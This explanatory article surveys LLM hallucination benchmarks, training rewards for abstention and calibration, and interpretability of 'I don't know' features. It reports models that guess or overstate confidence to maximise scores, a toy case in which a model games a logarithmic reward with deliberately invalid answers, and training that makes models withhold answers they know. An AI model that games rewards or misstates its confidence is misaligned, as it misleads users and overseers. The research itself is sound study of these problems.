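They tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. They wanted to see whether this simple check against hallucination would raise or lower the model's score. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

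| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer focused on leaderboard rank would leave it out. Under the open rubrics, it raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

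The small gains in the middle column show only that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer lowers the score. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining cannot raise the score, and the researchers replaced the original check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The original check also helps when the penalty is not stated, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 with an unstated penalty of 1. Most of the incentive to abstain comes from the penalty itself, but stating it lets the model adjust, which is why GPT-5 without the check scored 0.18 when told the penalty and 0.05 when not told.

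The models adjusted too little, however. They abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one case, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Announcing the rule evidently isn't enough for a model that overestimates its chances of being right, though developers could also build the same reward into training.

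Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model could learn to follow rubrics on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers without stating the penalty is closer to everyday use in this respect. Marking answers only as correct, wrong or abstained also gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn".

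### AA-Omniscience and the meaning of its hallucination rate

The most prominent current test that penalises guessing is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently evaluates AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to say so if they do not know, because this is better than a wrong answer. The rubric is only partly open, since the prompt does not give the size of the penalty.

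Another language model sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, wrong and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the benchmark reports:

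- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer.

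This rate is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, but people easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. This matches the net score of 20 listed for GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, which is 57 minus 37.

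Live in the Future's commentary *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* claimed that GPT-5.5 produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure comes from dividing 86% by 57%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The actual ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

The shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated for other models using the same definitions. Each row below lists two published figures and the values calculated from them. Rounding may shift the calculated hallucination rate by a few points.

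| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | original | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a milder form of the pattern from SimpleQA. They answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong answers.

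### How often current models guess

The newest figures come from a revised question set that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The top three do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as released that month.

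Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had lower accuracy and abstained far more often. Under binary scoring, Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Carbon leads by eight. A penalty of 3 would widen that lead to more than 40 if both models gave the same answers.

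Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the top score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. The breakdown of the score is more favorable, because Carbon lost most of the missing points by not answering or answering only in part, and about one answer in twenty was false. The article also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate, 4% against 11%. However, Argon answered fewer questions. Given its hallucination rate and a net score outside the top three, it must have answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly.

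A low hallucination rate is therefore not enough to make a model useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, which still used the original questions, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that never answered would have a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

At that launch, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. The best net score is now more than ten times as high, even though the revised set drops questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

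The change at Google has been especially large. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash on the original questions. Argon's 4% comes from a different question set, so the two rates are not exactly comparable, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Abstention seems to depend more on how a developer builds and tunes a model than on how much knowledge the model has.

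These rates don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues chose difficult questions by testing them on leading models. Users' questions are often easier, and users can turn on web search. But the researchers also told the models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Few users do this, so models may guess more readily in ordinary use. The benchmark questions are all in English, and OpenAI's GPT-5 generated them, which could favour related models.

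### Whether the scoreboards have changed

Some influential scores now include a penalty for guessing. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which developers and the press use to rank models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine binary benchmarks in the 2025 survey, and added AA-Omniscience. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also included AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality, a year after the AI Index noted how little attention hallucination benchmarks received.

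According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of the index gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. If the index applies these weights directly, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 30 would gain about 0.07 index points from one more correct answer and lose about 0.125 from one more wrong answer. Guessing instead of abstaining on another question would therefore raise its expected score only if it were at least 65% confident.

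Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change to main scoreboards, but it covers a small part of the index. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark with the same total weight, grades an agent's code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. An agent that honestly reports finding no solution presumably gets no credit there.

Developers are changing how they report results, but unevenly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model in 2026, used a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but object that its fixed 50% confidence threshold does not suit every use. They also point out that Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3, which the benchmark's creators had not intended.

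Factual reliability can also get worse between versions of a model. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, according to the system card addendum, the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI published these error rates only as a chart, but it gave figures for its health benchmark, where the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 while the average reply became about 12% shorter.

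## How post-training changes the willingness to say "I don't know"

The scoring rules used to rank finished models can also serve as rewards in post-training, where they change the model itself. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of replies that people preferred, or that a reward model predicts they would prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model answers questions that software can grade and training makes the successful responses more likely. In their usual form, none of these stages checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

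Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. In the best-known example, OpenAI found in 2023 that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often they were correct less closely.

Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. But if post-training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always picks A earns 0.6. Post-training therefore improves accuracy by pushing the probability of A towards 1, but A is still right only 60% of the time, so the probability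 no longer reflects the chance of being right.

Human ratings could add to the problem if raters prefer confident replies to hedged ones. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *AbstentionBench* that reward models favour definitive answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Rater bias could explain this overconfidence, but so could rewards for correctness alone.

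### Training on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning has a different risk, because the example answers, written by people or other models, may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that training a model to state such facts teaches it to make claims it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

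The researchers first identified which facts were new to the model. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. If the most probable answer was right all ten times, they classed it as highly known. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% highly known, with the rest in between. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

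The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole set, and the unknown facts had become harmful. A linear model fitted to the results gives

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

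where accuracy is in per cent, and *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model fail on facts it had previously always recalled. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on highly known facts. Since the model could answer these questions before fine-tuning, the errors did not come from knowledge gaps in pretraining. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about willingness to abstain.

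Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or by removing the unknown facts, which did not reduce accuracy. Keeping only the highly known facts gives worse results, though. At the best stopping point, training on them led to 40.5% accuracy on the full test, compared with 43.6% for facts that the model sometimes got right.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), reports that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it cannot answer, its response imitates the training answers to questions whose answers it did not already know. If those training answers were confident statements, the model responds confidently too, which suggests that examples of "I don't know" might teach it to abstain.

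### Which stages of training reduce abstention

AbstentionBench measures abstention more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They fall into six overlapping groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's pretraining
- questions whose answer depends on personal views
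- questions whose context lacks a key detail
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear

In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight. The benchmark counts this as abstention, along with saying "I don't know" or pointing out what is wrong with the question. A small language model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

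The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama and Qwen. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of the Tülu 3 models that the developers had released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both tended to increase appropriate abstention, except that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention overall. These results suggest that, at least for this recipe, the main cause of guessing is rewards for correctness rather than human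 preferences.

They also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average, even on the mathematics and science questions that reasoning training is meant to help with. The reasoning models sometimes invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Both were trained to imitate another model's written reasoning rather than with rewards, so Tülu 3 is the cleaner test of how rewards affect abstention.

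Longer reasoning did not reliably increase abstention. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent pattern. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so, with little increase in needless abstention.

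These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that developers can now build a model that combines high accuracy with frequent abstention. But that benchmark tests knowledge of obscure facts, so its results may not carry over to questions with a missing detail or a false premise.

### What a reward for correct answers does

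In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models with binary scoring as the reward, which tests Kalai and colleagues' argument that such scoring encourages guessing. After training on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, both models stopped abstaining altogether.

The effect on errors was less uniform. Llama 3.1 8B rarely abstained before training, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, so its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of all questions. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 32.5% of questions before training. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers rose further, from 44.5% to 63.0%. After training, neither model abstained, even when it failed to produce a correct answer. A reward for correctness can therefore make a model more accurate but less reliable.

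### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the model must also state how confident it is. After its reasoning, the model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses 0.01.

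If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*, and that maximum is *p*². If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

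This depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score also favours accurate confidence, but its penalties can outweigh the point for a correct answer. Unless the model is at least about 65% sure, it scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where a model had to predict which of five options would come next. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while with the Brier score it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, but a model rewarded only for calibration ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

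The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In training, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct, six other tests | Calibration error |
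|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, both calibration errors are almost exactly what a model would get if it always claimed 100% confidence. The error on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose closer to that constant 100%. The calibration reward produced confidence that varied with the question, but accuracy was about one point lower. It worked less well outside the training task, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points. The improvement on HotpotQA was also smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error was 0.23 with the calibration reward and 0.36 with the ordinary one.

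This method does not teach the model to abstain. Saying "I don't know" with zero confidence earns no reward, while any answer with some chance of being right earns a little, so the model should keep answering. Damani and colleagues report no abstention rate, but 37.9% of the model's HotpotQA answers were not correct, about the same as the 37.0% after ordinary training. The method does give users a confidence score they can act on. A program could hide every answer below 50% confidence in one setting and below 95% in another, without retraining the model.

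### Rewarding abstention without losing known answers

A more direct approach is to train the model to say "I don't know". One method, R-Tuning, finds questions that a model answers unreliably, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B using Natural Questions, then tested the model on a multiple-choice science exam. Before the training, the model answered 81.7% of the exam questions correctly. Afterwards, it abstained on 87.8% and answered only 10.3% correctly. The main objection to training for abstention is that a model may withhold answers it knows, as this result illustrates.

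Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often. TruthRL, a method Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should abstain when it is less than 50% confident. But training can make it abstain much more often than that.

The procedure generates a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. If a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, and the abstentions are 0.75 above it. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and each of these groups makes the model more likely to abstain. If the model comes to abstain every time, all rewards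 in a group are equal and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap", and in one of their runs the model abstained on every question.

#### KARL

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses each group of responses to estimate whether the model knows the answer. If at least one response is correct, the question counts as solvable, and a correct answer earns 1 point while an abstention or a wrong answer loses 1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. The estimate changes as the model learns, whereas R-Tuning labels the questions once in advance.

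In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the KARL rule and the other half use the plain binary reward. Under the plain reward, groups without a correct answer have no effect, which keeps the model out of the trap while it improves its recall. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL rule, which turns persistent errors into abstentions. When the first stage used only the plain reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

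The table gives shares of all Natural Questions test questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | correctness reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| | TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | correctness reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
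| | TruthRL | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Compared with the original model, KARL greatly reduced wrong answers and slightly increased correct ones. But this comparison understates how many correct answers are lost to abstention. Llama got 56.3% right when the reward encouraged it to answer everything. With KARL, its share of correct answers was 13.6 points lower than that, and its share of wrong answers was 27 points lower. Roughly a third of KARL's abstentions therefore replaced correct answers that the same model could have learned to give.

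Whether that is too many depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer counts as 1, KARL scores higher than the correctness reward for Llama when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5, and TruthRL scores higher than KARL when the penalty is above 1.5. For Qwen, TruthRL is already ahead of KARL at a penalty of 1, with a net score of 6.8 compared with 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because their reliability score penalizes heavy abstention. A medical service might reasonably prefer the more cautious model.

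KARL can also overestimate what a model knows, because it treats a question as solvable if even one guess is correct. If a model guessed at random among four options, at least one of eight guesses would be correct 90% of the time, and KARL would then penalise abstaining. This is less of a problem for open questions, such as those about birthdays, where lucky guesses are rare. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also hard to apply to long answers, which can be partly right.

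#### CalibraRL

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of lucky guesses in models that answer from retrieved text, in this case five Wikipedia passages per question. These models still need to abstain at times, because the passages may lack the answer or the model may misuse them.

The reward for answering depends on correctness and confidence:

*R* = 2*c* − 1 − 0.5(*q* − *c*)²

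As before, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but *q* is now the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a confidence that the model writes out. A wrong answer loses about 1.41 points when *q* is 0.9 and about 1.05 when *q* is 0.3.

The reward for abstaining depends on how well the other responses in the group did. The method initially treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then uses the number of correct and wrong answers, ignoring abstentions, to calculate the probability *b* that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%. An abstention earns 0.5(2*b* − 1) points.

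When one answer is correct and five are wrong, *b* is about 0.94 and CalibraRL gives an abstention 0.44 points. When five are correct and one is wrong, an abstention loses 0.44 points. KARL would treat both questions as solvable and penalise abstention on each. Under CalibraRL, a correct answer is still worth at least as much as an abstention, and an abstention is always worth more than a wrong answer.

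Zhang and colleagues report precision and two combined scores, which can be used to calculate the following shares of all Natural Questions test questions. These shares are not comparable with KARL's results because the models they tested read retrieved passages.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | before | 27.5% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
| | correctness reward | 49.5% | 0.1% | 50.5% |
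| | TruthRL | 33.7% | 46.9% | 19.4% |
| | CalibraRL | 26.5% | 61.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | before | 34.5% | 19.8% | 45.8% |
| | correctness reward | 48.0% | 0.1% | 51.9% |
| | TruthRL | 31.3% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| | CalibraRL | 30.6% | 45.8% | 23.6% |

CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL on this test, but with Llama it withheld about as many correct answers as wrong ones. Its net score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, was 14.4, compared with 14.3 for TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues emphasise precision, the share of given answers that are right, and "truthfulness", which counts every abstention as a success. A model that never answered would score 100% for truthfulness, and neither measure shows whether a model abstains too often.

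The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are better evidence for the method. There, Llama's correct answers rose from 51.1% to 60.9% and its wrong answers fell from 23.8% to 15.0%, while it still abstained on about a quarter of the questions. Llama was learning both to use the passages better and to abstain on the right questions. CalibraRL also reduced calibration error on answered questions by an average of 30.8% across both models and three datasets.

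Training a model to abstain on one kind of question may only partly carry over to another. After CalibraRL training on TriviaQA, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, although it still did better there than the untrained model. When trained directly on HotpotQA, it gave more right answers (20.7%) than wrong ones (15.5%).

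## What happens inside a model when it lacks the answer

Training can change a model's tendency to abstain only by changing the computation that runs before the first token of the answer. Researchers have started to study this computation, mostly in small open models, and have found internal signals that differ between questions a model can answer and questions it cannot. It is less clear why models often try to answer the questions they cannot get right, and the two leading explanations seem at first to contradict each other.

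### How the next token gets its score

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text. The list begins as a fixed entry for that token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's list at a time. Each of these components computes a list of the same length and adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

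After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final position, *r*, to score every token in its vocabulary. Each token *t* has its own list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and a constant, *b*ₜ. Its score is

*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ · *r* + *b*ₜ

The dot means that the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Higher scores become higher probabilities, and a lead of one point over another token makes a token about 2.7 times as probable. Since *r* is a sum of what the components added, each score is a sum too, so researchers can calculate how much any one component contributed to it directly. (The model also rescales the total before reading it, and the calculation treats that scale as fixed.)

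Researchers have traced part of the route from a name to a fact inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran Google's small Gemma 2 models on a name they knew and then on one they didn't. They copied pieces of the internal state from the first run into the second to find which pieces restored the known answer. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into the list of numbers for its last token, so the list for "Kalai" would also carry "Adam". Later heads then copy facts about the person from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model scores its next token.

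If a model didn't learn a person's birthday in training, its later attention heads have no date to copy, but the question still raises the scores the model gives to dates in general.

### Signals of familiarity

The raw values are hard to interpret, so Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features or directions, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. The names in the experiment belonged to basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

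Researchers found features inside language models that separated known names from unknown ones almost completely, for all four kinds of name they tested. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. One feature was active on known names, including Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unknown names, including "Michael Joordan", a player called Wilson Brown and *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

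These features affect whether the model abstains. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially added the unknown-name feature to the smaller model's internal state, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced abstention only slightly across all the questions. The added signal was about twice as large as the whole internal state it joined, so these tests show what a feature can do when forced but are weaker evidence of its normal influence. In a better test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could add the unknown-name feature to the internal state, and abstentions fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

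The features came from the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions, but they still controlled abstention in the chat version. Pretraining had apparently left a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training linked that signal to the response "I don't have that information." The link is weak, however. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

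An unfamiliar name makes a model more likely to abstain and also interferes with its recall of facts. The attention heads that copy facts attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, and adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced that attention.

#### Abstention as the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline to answer by default. Its assistant role activates a group of features that lead to replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find". Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Features for known people and known answers suppress them, and the model then answers.

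When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the known-answer features, which suppress the can't-answer features, and the model replies "Basketball". The model apologises when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. Part of the network still promotes naming a sport, but the can't-answer features outweigh it. Without the assistant format, nothing suppresses the guess, and the same model continues a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

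Interventions on these features mostly support this explanation. Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes makes it express doubt. But boosting the unfamiliar-name features is not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes have to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

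#### A familiar name with a missing fact

On this account, the danger arises when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. For a less well-known researcher, it responded that it could not name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the features for known people and known answers, and suppressing those features far enough made the model decline to name a paper for him too.

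Recognizing a name is a poor substitute for knowing a particular fact about the person. It is a reasonable shortcut because a model has usually learned something about a person whose name it has seen often, but it fails when the model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows only as the author of papers. DeepSeek-V3 may have gone wrong about Kalai in this way, though nobody has checked its internal state on that question.

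Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal tied more closely to the question than to the name. They looked at a position between the question and the answer, and left out questions the model declined to answer. One feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", said of a fire's cause. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one only about 73% of the time. Even so, the model contained some information that the fact was missing, and it answered anyway.

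### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, set out to find where such information gets lost. They treat hallucination as a failure of control, meaning that the model has signs that a question is unanswerable and answers it anyway. They measure the choice at the moment before the first token. The abstaining tokens are 17 openings such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). Every other token in the vocabulary counts as answering. The margin is

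*Δ* = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

The model favours answering when the margin *Δ* is zero or more. In one example, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, which made its best answering token about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token.

A single token is a crude measure, since "I" can also begin "I think it was July". But the margin's sign matched the behaviour of the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

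The researchers tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The unanswerable questions included some that nobody can answer, some about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some that require several documents, one of which is missing. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But on average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin that favoured answering, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model.

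The opposite error was about as common. Averaged over the same models, the margin favoured abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. On the questions with several documents, Llama 3.1 8B favoured answering only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones but abstaining on 74% of the answerable ones. These models separate the two kinds of question imperfectly, and which error they make more often depends heavily on the task.

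#### Finding the components

To find which components influence the choice between answering and abstaining, Nguyen and colleagues added gates to attention heads and feed-forward blocks, each adjustable from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They adjusted only the gates, not the model's weights, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to close every gate in one run and to open every gate in another. A component that stayed on despite pressure to close was "commitment-promoting", and one that stayed off despite pressure to open was "abstention-promoting". Components that turned off in the first run and on in the second were irrelevant to the choice.

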